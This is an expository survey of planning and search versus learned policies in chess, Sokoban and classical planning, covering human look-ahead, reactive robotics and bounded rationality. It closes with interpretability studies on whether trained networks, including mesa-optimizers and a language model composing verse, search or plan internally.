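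In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue that a network that will play without search should not be trained to imitate one. A move worth examining in a search is not always the best one to play immediately. The training games also come from a program that searches, and a weaker player without search reaches different positions. They therefore took a released version of the Chessformer network and trained it further on the results of games it played against itself without search. A penalty kept it from abandoning moves it had originally rated as promising. Its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles and from 77% to 81% on forced checkmates in four moves, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. Another version, trained only on puzzles, improved most at tactics but lost about 260 rating points in games. High puzzle scores like those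 of Ruoss and colleagues are therefore weak evidence of playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues also avoid the word "grandmaster", because the ratings come from fast online games or matches between programs, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

A well-trained policy without search can still outperform a weaker one with search. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that a network called ChessLFM gained about 310 points from its search but took 30 times as long over each move. Two other networks without search were still 50 to 70 points stronger than ChessLFM with search.

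### How much search a given amount of training replaces

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this exchange in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, and had these play one another. On the largest board, Jones also varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in training computation allowed a roughly 15-fold cut in computation per move at the same playing strength. The exchange ends at one position per move, because the search cannot be cut further.

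Suppose that training a program costs a million units of computation, and that each move then costs 225 units:

| Training cost | Cost per move | Moves needed to repay the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 225 | – |
| 10 million | 15 | About 43,000 |
| 100 million | 1 | About 6.4 million |

The second increase in training uses ten times as much compute as the first, and there is much less search left to save, so the savings take far longer to make up for the extra training. A program that plays online all day may make 6.4 million moves, but somebody organising one conference will never make that many decisions.

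Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, but it did not. Jones's suggested explanation is that a search needs to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all the positions that may arise. The exact rate at which training compute can replace search compute may not hold elsewhere, because the best networks already played perfectly on these small boards, and networks are not perfect at most planning problems.

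Language models do the equivalent of more search when they write out longer reasoning, or make several attempts and keep the best. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a smaller model given more computation per answer can outperform a larger one on difficult reasoning tasks, depending on the task and on how the model searches or checks its answers.

Mathematical models give some idea of what the trade-off between training and search depends on. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified system in which a judge chooses among several attempts. In this system, extra attempts help more than extra training if the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) divides a fixed budget between training examples and attempts. Up to a point, more training also makes each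 additional attempt more useful, so training should get a larger share of the budget than its direct benefit would suggest. Neither analysis gives a fixed exchange rate between training and search like the one in Hex.

### From 29 blocks to 488

In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) gave a planner small practice problems and an untrained heuristic, a neural network that estimates how many steps remain if the agent takes a given action. The network works with any number of objects, so a planner can train it on small problems and use it on large ones.

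The planner tries to solve a practice problem with weighted A*, a version of A* that counts the estimate double and so heads more directly for the goal. Training then moves the estimate for each action towards

min(steps left in the plan found, 1 + lowest estimate in the next state)

If the search has found a plan with 12 steps left, for example, the target is at most 12. If the action is not part of a plan the search has found, only the second term applies. Actions that lead to dead ends get a fixed penalty. The planner then uses the improved heuristic in its next search.

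After training, the agent can stop searching and simply take the action with the lowest estimate. In the blocks puzzle, the training problems had at most 29 blocks and the test problems up to 488, for which a sample solution took 1,786 steps. The agent solved all 90 test problems without search. Aichmüller and colleagues also tested the heuristic with a search of up to 10,000 steps or one hour, and compared both with LAMA, the planner with hand-designed heuristics. These are some of the results, as shares of 90 problems solved:

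| Domain | Learned heuristic, no search | Learned heuristic, with search | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 100% | 79% | 61% |
| Spanner | 100% | 27% | 33% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% | 77% |
| Satellite | 61% | 33% | 100% |
| Floortile | 20% | 28% | 13% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% | 44% |

In the first four domains, search made the results worse. Aichmüller and colleagues explain that the network had learned to rank the actions available in one state, which is all that an agent without search needs. A search also has to compare states in different parts of the problem, and the network's estimates were less reliable for those comparisons. In addition, the largest problems had huge numbers of actions. One problem in the sandwich domain had more than 46 million in its starting state.

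Blocks and Spanner each have a simple rule that works at any size. In Blocks, the rule is to unstack everything first, and in Spanner it is to pick up every spanner along the way. Sokoban has no known rule like this, and Aichmüller and colleagues say that no perfect general policy exists for such intractable domains. On a separate set of 1,000 small Sokoban levels, the agent solved 681 without search and all 1,000 with search, which examined 207 states on average.

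The method also needs search to solve some problems before the heuristic is any good. In a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles, the planner solved none of the practice problems, so the heuristic had no solutions to learn from. Other learning methods, which allowed more search after each failure, did solve the puzzle.

### Practice and look-ahead in people

If practice replaced search in people, experts would look less far ahead than beginners. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes a continuing debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead.

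van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 4 × 9 board. They built a model of a player who judges positions by the patterns on the board, explores the most promising continuations first, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. By fitting the model to people's moves, they could estimate how far each person looked ahead. The model also helped to predict how long people thought and where they looked.

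Thirty people played for five sessions. Their estimated look-ahead grew by about a quarter of a move per session, although they also played faster. Their average rating rose by 90 points, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Their judgement of positions got slightly worse, which lowered their rating by about 7 points. Look-ahead also deepened among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100games. Their judgement improved, from a lower starting point.

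Better players were also better at remembering the patterns that the model uses to judge a position. van Opheusden and colleagues think that practice helps people recognise patterns faster, so they can examine more positions in the same time and search further ahead. A hundred games is not much practice, however, and the researchers expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess. The model's estimate that people search four to six moves ahead is also higher than people's own reports and depends on assumptions about when they stop searching, though the estimated depth increased with practice under a range of these assumptions.

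People also cut their search short by ignoring some branches, even when this leads to worse results. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers moved among six boxes on a screen, using one of two buttons for each move. Every move won or lost a known amount, and participants had to plan between two and eight moves, so there were up to 256 possible sequences. Some moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group, and could be followed by a gain of 140. In the 140 group, there was always an equally good route that avoided the large loss, but in the other two groups, avoiding it could reduce a participant's total winnings.

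Forty of the 46 people were more likely to stop thinking ahead after a large loss than after other moves. This tendency was about as strong in the groups where it reduced earnings as in the groups where it didn't. A model that included it predicted 91% of choices, compared with 77% for a model that always looked ahead to the end. A general dislike of losses did not explain the difference. Huys and colleagues conclude that this kind of pruning is a reflex. It saves effort, but people keep doing it when it stops being useful.

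People are more flexible in deciding which options to examine. In another experiment, participants planned a route of three moves through a web of places with hidden gains and losses. They could click on a place to see what it held, but every click took three seconds. The researchers calculated that the best strategy was to click only when the expected improvement in the route was worth the delay. Participants earned 0.92 points less per trial than the maximum possible with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than if they had clicked at random. They mostly followed whichever path looked best so far and tended to stop once it was clearly better than the others. When the large gains and losses were all at the ends of the paths, people searched deep along one path before trying another. When these were all at the beginning, people compared the first steps instead. This suggests that people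 adapt their search to the problem, at least when they can see that each look ahead takes time.

### Rare situations

The main objection to replacing search with training is that stored answers are least reliable in rare situations. A pattern that occurs in one of every million chess positions would appear about 530 times in the training data of Ruoss and colleagues, but one that occurs in one of every ten billion would probably not appear at all. A search can work out an answer from the rules, however rare the position.

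Results from PushWorld, a puzzle game similar to Sokoban, support the objection. Aichmüller and colleagues trained their heuristic on computer-generated levels, then tested it on new generated levels and on levels designed by people, which had larger and more varied shapes. Without search, the agent solved 93 of the 200 generated levels but only 5 of the 63 designed ones. With search, it solved all 200 generated levels and 48 of the designed ones. The designed levels needed new solutions, whereas the policy for the blocks puzzle could handle problems far larger than any in training because the same rule still solved them.

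Search doesn't always help in unfamiliar situations, however, because poor value estimates can mislead it, as in the Transport and Satellite problems.

An agent could instead search briefly among the actions its policy ranks highest. In chess, this would often be enough. When the network that Miłosz and colleagues started from failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice in 71% of cases. But it gave some right moves a probability below about 5%, and the extra training did not teach it to choose any of these. A search limited to the highest-ranked moves could miss them too, so the agent would have to search more widely.

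## The view that an agent should plan little and act early

A long plan relies on many predictions. If a planner predicts the result of each action correctly nine times out of ten, a 20-step plan has a 12% chance of going as predicted, however well the planner searched. This problem doesn't arise in chess, because the rules never change and the players can see the whole board. But a kitchen or a city changes while the agent is thinking, and the agent starts out knowing only part of it.

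Some researchers conclude that an agent in such a world should plan little and act early. It can take a step, look at the result, and decide again, because looking usually takes less effort than predicting and is more accurate. In an example from Georgeff and Lansky (1987), a traveller going to the airport learns much of what the plan would need, such as which lane to get into, only on the way.

### The world as its own best model

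Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a radical version of this argument in 1991. His main example of what was wrong with robotics was Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Shakey turned camera images into a description of its surroundings, which a planning program used to work out a sequence of actions. Brooks thought this worked only because Shakey's makers had prepared its surroundings carefully. The rooms were evenly lit and bare except for a few large blocks and wedges whose faces were different colours. Twenty years later, no mobile robot could do everything in an ordinary office that Shakey had done in those rooms.

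In the 1980s, an American military project tried to make a vehicle follow a road by camera. The first programs built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planned a path along it, but the model was sometimes absurdly wrong. Two teams then gave up on the model. Their programs found the road in the camera image and steered to stay on it, which worked.

Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that can see a chair doesn't need to remember where the chair is, and what it sees is never out of date. His robots had layers of simple control, each connecting sensors to motors, and no central planner. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a higher one could send it towards a distant spot. A robot like this can cross a busy room without planning a route.

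### Plans as advice

In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) criticised the idea that a plan is like a computer program, which a clever planner writes and a simple "executive" carries out exactly. Such a plan is infeasible to compute in general, fails when something unexpected happens, and has to specify every detail. It may also refer to "block A" without giving the agent a way to tell which object in front of it is block A.

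The executive will also miss lucky chances. Suppose someone is walking to the kitchen to fetch a pen. Even a simple executive will notice a closed kitchen door because it stops the plan, but the executive will walk past a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen because the pen doesn't stop anything. A planner can add a check for closed doors, but it can't list every useful thing that might turn up.

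Agre and Chapman's program Pengi plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. Suppose no cube is in line with a bee, but the penguin can kick one cube against another so that it stops in line. A classical planner might produce four steps: walk to the cube, kick it, walk round it, and kick it again. While carrying out this plan, the program would have to keep checking that the bee had not wandered off and that no other bee had moved the cubes. Pengi makes no plan and instead looks for certain arrangements on the screen, each of which suggests an action. It makes the last kick because the cube beside the penguin is in line with a bee, and it needs no record of the earlier steps. If the bee moves, Pengi detects a different arrangement and acts on that. Agre and Chapman report that it plays a decent game, though it regularly does silly things in situations they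 had not prepared it for.

Pengi is a hand-written policy. Matthew Ginsberg, another AI researcher, objected that a system with a ready response for every possible state would be infeasibly large, and Chapman defended Pengi against this. Pengi has rules for "the bee I am chasing", which cover any bee in any position, instead of separate rules for bee 34 and bee 35. The learned policy that restacked 488 blocks shows that a rule of this kind can handle large problems, but only in domains where such a rule exists.

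Agre and Chapman accept that many activities require plans, and that Pengi might need one if the game were harder. They think such a plan should work like advice to a sensible person. In one small test, three people who didn't know the area walked about three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station, using one sentence of directions. The sentence left out a detour around a fence and named a street that had no sign at that corner. The missing sign bothered all three, but they went the right way. The directions included "up the hill" without specifying which hill, because the walkers would see only one when they got there. A plan can be this short if the agent can fill the gaps by looking around.

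Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, had already reached a similar view. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) contrasts two ways of navigating at sea. A European navigator charts a course beforehand and tries to stay on it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with only a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his course.

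Suchman argues that all action resembles Trukese navigation, even when people have a plan. People use plans to think about what they will do and to explain it afterwards, but a plan doesn't determine each action. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the detail because the traveller can also see the ground. On this account, it makes sense for plans to be vague, because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which they will have to act.

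A short walk by three people is weak evidence about planning in general. Suchman, like Agre and Chapman, describes how people use plans but doesn't measure how much better or worse people would do with more planning.

### Plans as commitments

An agent that decides afresh at every moment must keep reconsidering all its options. The philosopher Michael Bratman based a middle position on this problem in a 1987 book on intention. He argued that people make plans partly to stop thinking about some questions.

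In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned this account into a design for an artificial agent. An agent that has decided to attend a meeting this afternoon can ignore any option that would make it miss the meeting, concentrate on how to get there, and assume in its other plans that it will be there. Plans should be stable, because an agent that keeps reconsidering them saves no thought. They should also be partial. For example, someone can decide to buy a book on the way home and leave open the route and the credit card.

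In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock gives further reasons for leaving details open. A person can plan a trip to Los Angeles before knowing the flight times, and someone going to the kitchen to make coffee doesn't decide beforehand where to put each foot. A plan with fewer fixed details is also less likely to conflict with what the person later decides to do.

In the design by Bratman and colleagues, a filter discards any new option that conflicts with the agent's plans. The filter has to be much cheaper to run than proper deliberation, or it would save nothing. A second mechanism can override it when an option looks important enough to reopen the question. They call an agent *cautious* when it reconsiders a plan and *bold* when it carries on. Their example is a repair robot called Rosie, which arrives with a new picture tube to fix a faulty display:

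| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Whether this was best |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, which is slightly better than replacing it | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, the thinking cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Reconsiders, and replaces it anyway | No, the thinking changed nothing |
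| A spare tube on site, worse than the new one | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube on site, slightly better and easy to compare | Carries on | No |
| A spare tube on site, slightly better, but comparing would delay important work | Carries on | Yes |

No design gets all such cases right. An agent that reconsidered only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change would, in effect, already know which option was better and could switch without reconsidering. A designer can only set how sensitive the override is. If Rosie reconsiders less often, it wastes less time but misses more good alternatives.

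The best setting depends partly on how fast the world changes. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) studied this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes with tiles while holes appear and disappear. Bold agents, which finished each plan before considering another, did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents, which reconsidered their plans often, lost time checking plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed fast, because they dropped plans for holes that had vanished and noticed new ones. Agents could also combine the two approaches by reconsidering only after certain events, such as when their target hole disappeared.

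In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Martha Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to manage fuel and could earn extra points by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each combination. The most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every rate between the slowest and the fastest, and its advantage first grew and then shrank as the world sped up. In the slowest world, agents usually had time to consider everything, so thinking less helped little. Faster worlds offered more options and less time to think about them, which favoured commitment, but missing an opportunity also did more harm. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything.

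Unlike Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, the committed agent never did significantly worse than the agent it was compared with, even when the world changed quickly. This may be because Pollack's filter could still let the agent reconsider sometimes. Both experiments used simple tasks in an artificial world, so they are weak evidence of how committed to a plan a cook or a conference organiser should be.

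### When to stop thinking

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated the same problem as a calculation. In work published around 1990, they proposed that an agent should regard a computation as an action with costs and benefits of its own. The agent should carry out one more computation only if

expected gain from a better choice > cost of the delay

Suppose a driver has to choose between a motorway, which takes 50 minutes, and a back road, which takes either 42 or 62. The driver thinks both times are equally likely, and could find out which is right by studying a map. Without the map, the motorway is better, because the back road takes 52 minutes on average. With the map, the driver will take the back road half the time, in 42 minutes, and the motorway the other half, in 50. That averages 46 minutes, which saves four, so the driver should study the map only if doing so takes less than four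 minutes, and otherwise leave right away.

If the only possible times for the back road were 51 and 53 minutes, studying the map would have no value, because the driver would choose the motorway in both cases. Thinking helps only when it might change what the agent does. Under the rule, an agent should think hardest about options that are close in value and uncertain, and ignore those that are clearly worse.

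Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation, and an agent that did this exactly might never act. Russell and Wefald used approximations, such as assuming that the agent will act immediately after the next computation. This keeps the calculation quick, but it undervalues computations that help only in combination. If the driver would change their mind only after checking both a map and a timetable, each check seems worthless by itself. The filter in Bratman and colleagues' design is a cruder approximation, because the kinds of option worth thinking about are fixed in advance.

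### Looking a few steps ahead

An agent can also plan a few steps, take the first one, look at the result, and plan again. Engineers call this *model predictive control* or *receding-horizon control*. In the running example, an agent that looks three steps ahead compares 1,000 sequences each time and at most 20,000 in all, instead of 10²⁰. If each prediction is right nine times out of ten, a three-step forecast is right 73% of the time. The agent also corrects its errors after every step.

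The saving depends on whether the agent can recognise progress after three steps. To do so, it needs either a value estimate for the states where its look-ahead stops or subgoals it can reach within those steps. The 20-digit lock has neither, so a short look-ahead would be no better than guessing.

A shorter planning horizon saves computation and can also lead to better decisions. Nan Jiang and colleagues showed this in 2015 for agents that learn their world model from limited data. They shortened the horizon by making the agent discount later rewards more heavily than its real goal required. With little data, the agent often did better at its real goal this way, and the best horizon grew longer as the data increased.

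For example, suppose one action gives 50 points immediately. Each of 20 others gives nothing immediately but has a 1% chance of leading to 1,000 points later, so it is worth only 10 on average. An agent that counts later rewards has tried each action five times. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 has led to the 1,000 points, and the agent will then estimate that action's worth at 200 or more and choose it over the 50. An agent that counts only immediate rewards will take the 50. With 10,000 trials of each action, the agent that counts later rewards would estimate the 20 accurately, and it could also find delayed rewards that are worth pursuing.

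Jiang and colleagues compared planning too far ahead with an inaccurate model to overfitting, where a statistical model with too much freedom fits the noise in its data. A longer horizon lets the planner choose among more policies, which makes it more likely to pick one that looks good only because of the model's errors. The advice to plan less therefore applies most strongly to an agent that is new to its surroundings, and an agent that knows them well can look further ahead.

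### Things out of sight and steps that can't be undone

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in 1991. He described Brooks as holding that about 97% of behaviour needs no representation, and that researchers will misunderstand the rest unless they explain that 97% first. Kirsh accepted that agents may do a great deal without representation, but argued that some tasks depend on things the senses can't supply at the time. People predict what somebody else is about to do, take precautions against things that haven't happened, and work out how to rearrange a refrigerator so that a new pot will fit. In each case they need a mental representation of something that isn't in front of them. Someone making pasta at six, for example, has to know that the shop will close, which they can't learn by looking at its open door.

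Brooks mainly opposed the use of a complete, objective model in which the agent identifies and tracks every object. *Intelligence without Representation*, a 2020 retrospective that shares its title with one of his papers, quotes him remarking that critics often mistook this for a rejection of all representation. Kirsh's examples don't require such a complete model, but they require more than reacting to what is visible. A recent theorem also suggests that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain some kind of world model.

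Prediction matters most before a step that the agent can't undo. An agent that replans can drive back after a wrong turn, but it can't free a Sokoban box from a corner or recover the gluten-free sandwiches after other children have eaten them. Russell and Wefald's rule already allows for this because it includes the loss from a mistake. Suppose a quick decision is wrong one time in five. If a mistake wastes five minutes, the expected loss is one minute, so thinking for longer than that isn't worthwhile. If a mistake wastes five hours, the expected loss is an hour, so it is worth spending half an hour on thought that prevents the mistake.

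Someone organising a conference should therefore think carefully before signing a contract for the venue, but can leave the seating until the day. To apply this, an agent must recognise an irreversible step before taking it. It is easy to see that a contract is binding, but a push in Sokoban that makes the puzzle unsolvable looks like any other push, and a player may have to look many moves ahead to tell the difference.

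## Whether trained networks search internally

A chess network that picks its move in a single pass, with no search program around it, may still work out future moves internally. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the outputs are good, without anyone specifying the steps, so people have to find out afterwards what the network computes. If strong networks search internally, training has moved the search into the network rather than removed it, but if they contain only rules for recognising situations, an agent can plan well without looking ahead at all.

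### The argument from short programs

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked when training would produce a network that searches possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. They called such a network a *mesa-optimizer*.

A program that can solve any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a long one. The first argument is that if training favours networks that amount to short programs, it might produce a general maze solver even when the agent only ever sees one maze.

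Their second argument is about variety. Suppose an agent meets N kinds of situation, and each needs its own policy. Training has a total effort P to spend. It can spend f(x) of this on building a search that contributes x in whatever situation the agent is in, and the rest goes into rules, spread over all N kinds. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and building a search that adds 10 in each kind of situation uses 200 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, rules alone give each one 100, while rules and search together give 90. With 100 kinds, rules alone give 10, and the combination gives 18. Adding search therefore helps when there are enough kinds of situation.

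Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and they list conditions that work against inner search. A penalty on running time favours rules worked out in advance. Training also changes a network in small steps, so it may never produce a search algorithm if a partly formed one is useless. They expected most networks of the time to be collections of rules, but thought chess was so varied that a plain network that played it well would plausibly have to contain something like a tree search. Such networks now exist, so researchers can check whether they search internally.

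### Vendrov's reply and Wentworth's answer

Ivan Vendrov replied in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that program length is the wrong measure. Perhaps the shortest program for sorting a list is one that shuffles it at random until it happens to be in order, which is hopelessly slow. Human programmers like short programs because they save the programmers' time. Gradient descent, the usual training method, works with a fixed amount of computation, since the network has a set number of layers and runs all of them whatever they compute. A search would use up steps that could have run a better set of rules, so Vendrov expected rules to beat search in most tasks. He made an exception for tasks like random mazes, which have few regularities for rules to exploit.

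John Wentworth gave two reasons why a search might be worthwhile. The first was that heuristics, and ways of making them such as relaxation, can serve many goals. The second was that a planner that accepts any goal can use the same method on its subproblems, so the network has to store that method only once.

Vendrov said this moved him substantially towards expecting something like A* inside networks. But he thought the second reason applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly. A transformer passes its input through each layer once, so it would presumably need a copy of the method in every layer that used it, unless it wrote out its intermediate results and read them back.

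Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "search". Vendrov used it to mean evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, and he considered a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluated. Wentworth meant any process that can take any of a broad range of goals and return a plan for it. Suppose someone planning a trip to the shops finds a free hour first and then picks whichever shop is nearest. Wentworth would call this a good search, but Vendrov would call it not very search-like, because the person considers a few options where A* might consider millions.

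Wentworth and Vendrov disagree about what training produces. Wentworth expects a capable network to contain a general method that accepts many goals and uses the same parts of the network for all of them. Vendrov expects that it would mostly contain separate rules for separate kinds of situation, and would search only where rules do badly.

### Reading activations and changing them

As a network processes an input, each layer produces numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as the move a chess network would make two turns later. The probe has to be simple, because a complicated one might compute the answer itself. To check for this, researchers also train probes on an untrained network's activations or on the raw input. If the probe does much better on the trained network's activations, they probably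 contain the information.

The network may still not use that information, or may have got it without planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, but producing them takes no planning.

In the other kind of test, researchers change the activations and observe what the network does. *Patching* copies in activations from a run on a different input, *ablation* sets some activations to zero, and *steering* adds a chosen pattern. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the network was using that information. Even then, researchers don't know how the network arrived at it. If the activations encode a future move, the network may have compared several lines of play, or it may have recognised a familiar pattern and its usual continuation. If a change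 has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information, because the information may be spread over several places.

### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a good game for testing whether networks search internally, because it resembles a maze and offers few shortcuts. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a world model or search program. The network runs its three layers three times before each move.

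For every square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at once, and a longer route sometimes replaced a blocked one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate.

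Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way round, and another 200 in which it could push a box a short or a long way. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size. The figures are the shares of attempts in which the agent solved the level by the long route:

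| Layer changed | Long walk, probe's patterns | Long walk, random patterns | Long push, probe's patterns | Long push, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random patterns varied widely, but the probe's patterns did better in every case. But the levels were simple, and most needed little long-term planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes similar probes tested on hard levels, which a greedy player can't solve.

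Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of this type makes its plans. Its memory has 96 *channels*, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number on a square means, for example, that the agent will push a box to the right from there. The network builds a route roughly as follows:

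1. It marks squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends each mark one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. It prefers to go straight and turns when it can't.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

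The network stores no lengths for its routes. Short ones tend to win because they connect a box to a target sooner.

To test this description, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing a random 37 of them lowered it by 41.3%. Erasing the 37 non-path channels lowered it by only 10.5%. When the researchers made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the network could solve a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found the same main parts in four other networks trained separately.

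Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. The network fits the definition fairly well, since it builds candidate routes, rejects some and keeps the stronger ones. But Sokoban is close to the case that Vendrov had exempted, and the network is recurrent, which he thought would help. Its search method works wherever the boxes and targets are, but nobody has shown that it can serve a goal other than putting boxes on targets. The result shows that training can produce internal search, but it is much weaker evidence about how often this happens.

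### Future moves inside Leela's network

Search would be harder for Leela's chess network, a transformer that uses each of its 15 layers only once. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network without Leela's tree search. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for signs of a future move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

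The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solved and a weaker network did not, since these were the most likely to need look-ahead. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. For each puzzle, they made a slightly different position, for instance by removing one piece. They picked changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they copied Leela's activations from the altered position into its run on the original, one square at a time.

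If the network looks ahead, patching h4 should make it less likely to give up the knight, even though no piece moves to h4 until later. The results across the puzzles fitted this prediction. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's second move lands typically had an effect large enough to lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares would have lowered it only to about 37%.

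Jenner and colleagues also found that one *attention head*, a part of the network that carries information between squares, often carried it from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. When they set the single number controlling this link to zero, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had much less effect. A probe could read the later move from the network's activations 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

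This is strong evidence that the network uses future moves, at least in difficult puzzles it solves. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and search in Vendrov's sense requires comparing several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) therefore used 609 puzzles in which the network rated two moves about equally. Patching the square of one move made the network more likely to choose the other. Patching the square of a later move in one line often had the same effect, so the network seems to take into account where each line leads.

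Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the traces were faint by then. The same attention head could handle the third, fifth and seventh moves if they formed a similar pattern of squares, which suggests a reusable method. But that head was more important in lines ending in checkmate and another head was more important in other lines, which is closer to Vendrov's separate rules. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

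### Solutions that the network discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that the same network would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at some earlier layer, but the network's final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

The network still looked ahead in these positions. A probe could read the later move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved, and patching gave similar results in both groups. But 87.3% of the discarded solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network preferred safe play, which training would have encouraged because it is right in most positions.

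The researchers tested this by steering a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously failed, but got 129 wrong that it used to solve. Leela's training targets didn't favor the safe move either. When the researchers ran the tree search that produces those targets on these puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average.

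Look-ahead is therefore one influence on this network's move, and learned rules about safety can outweigh it. Hubinger and colleagues were right that a strong chess network would learn something like looking ahead, but the network combines this with the rules that Vendrov expected. Vendrov had agreed that search is a matter of degree. Even when researchers find a planning method inside a network, they can't assume that the network will follow its results.

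### Words chosen in advance

A language model writes one *token* (usually a word or part of one) at a time. It can write out a plan before it answers, but it might also plan within its activations, where readers of the text can't see it.

Anthropic reported evidence of this in 2025 from its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Activations representing "rabbit" were present before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In another test, the researchers inserted a word they had chosen into the activations for each of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. It often built a sensible line around the new ending.

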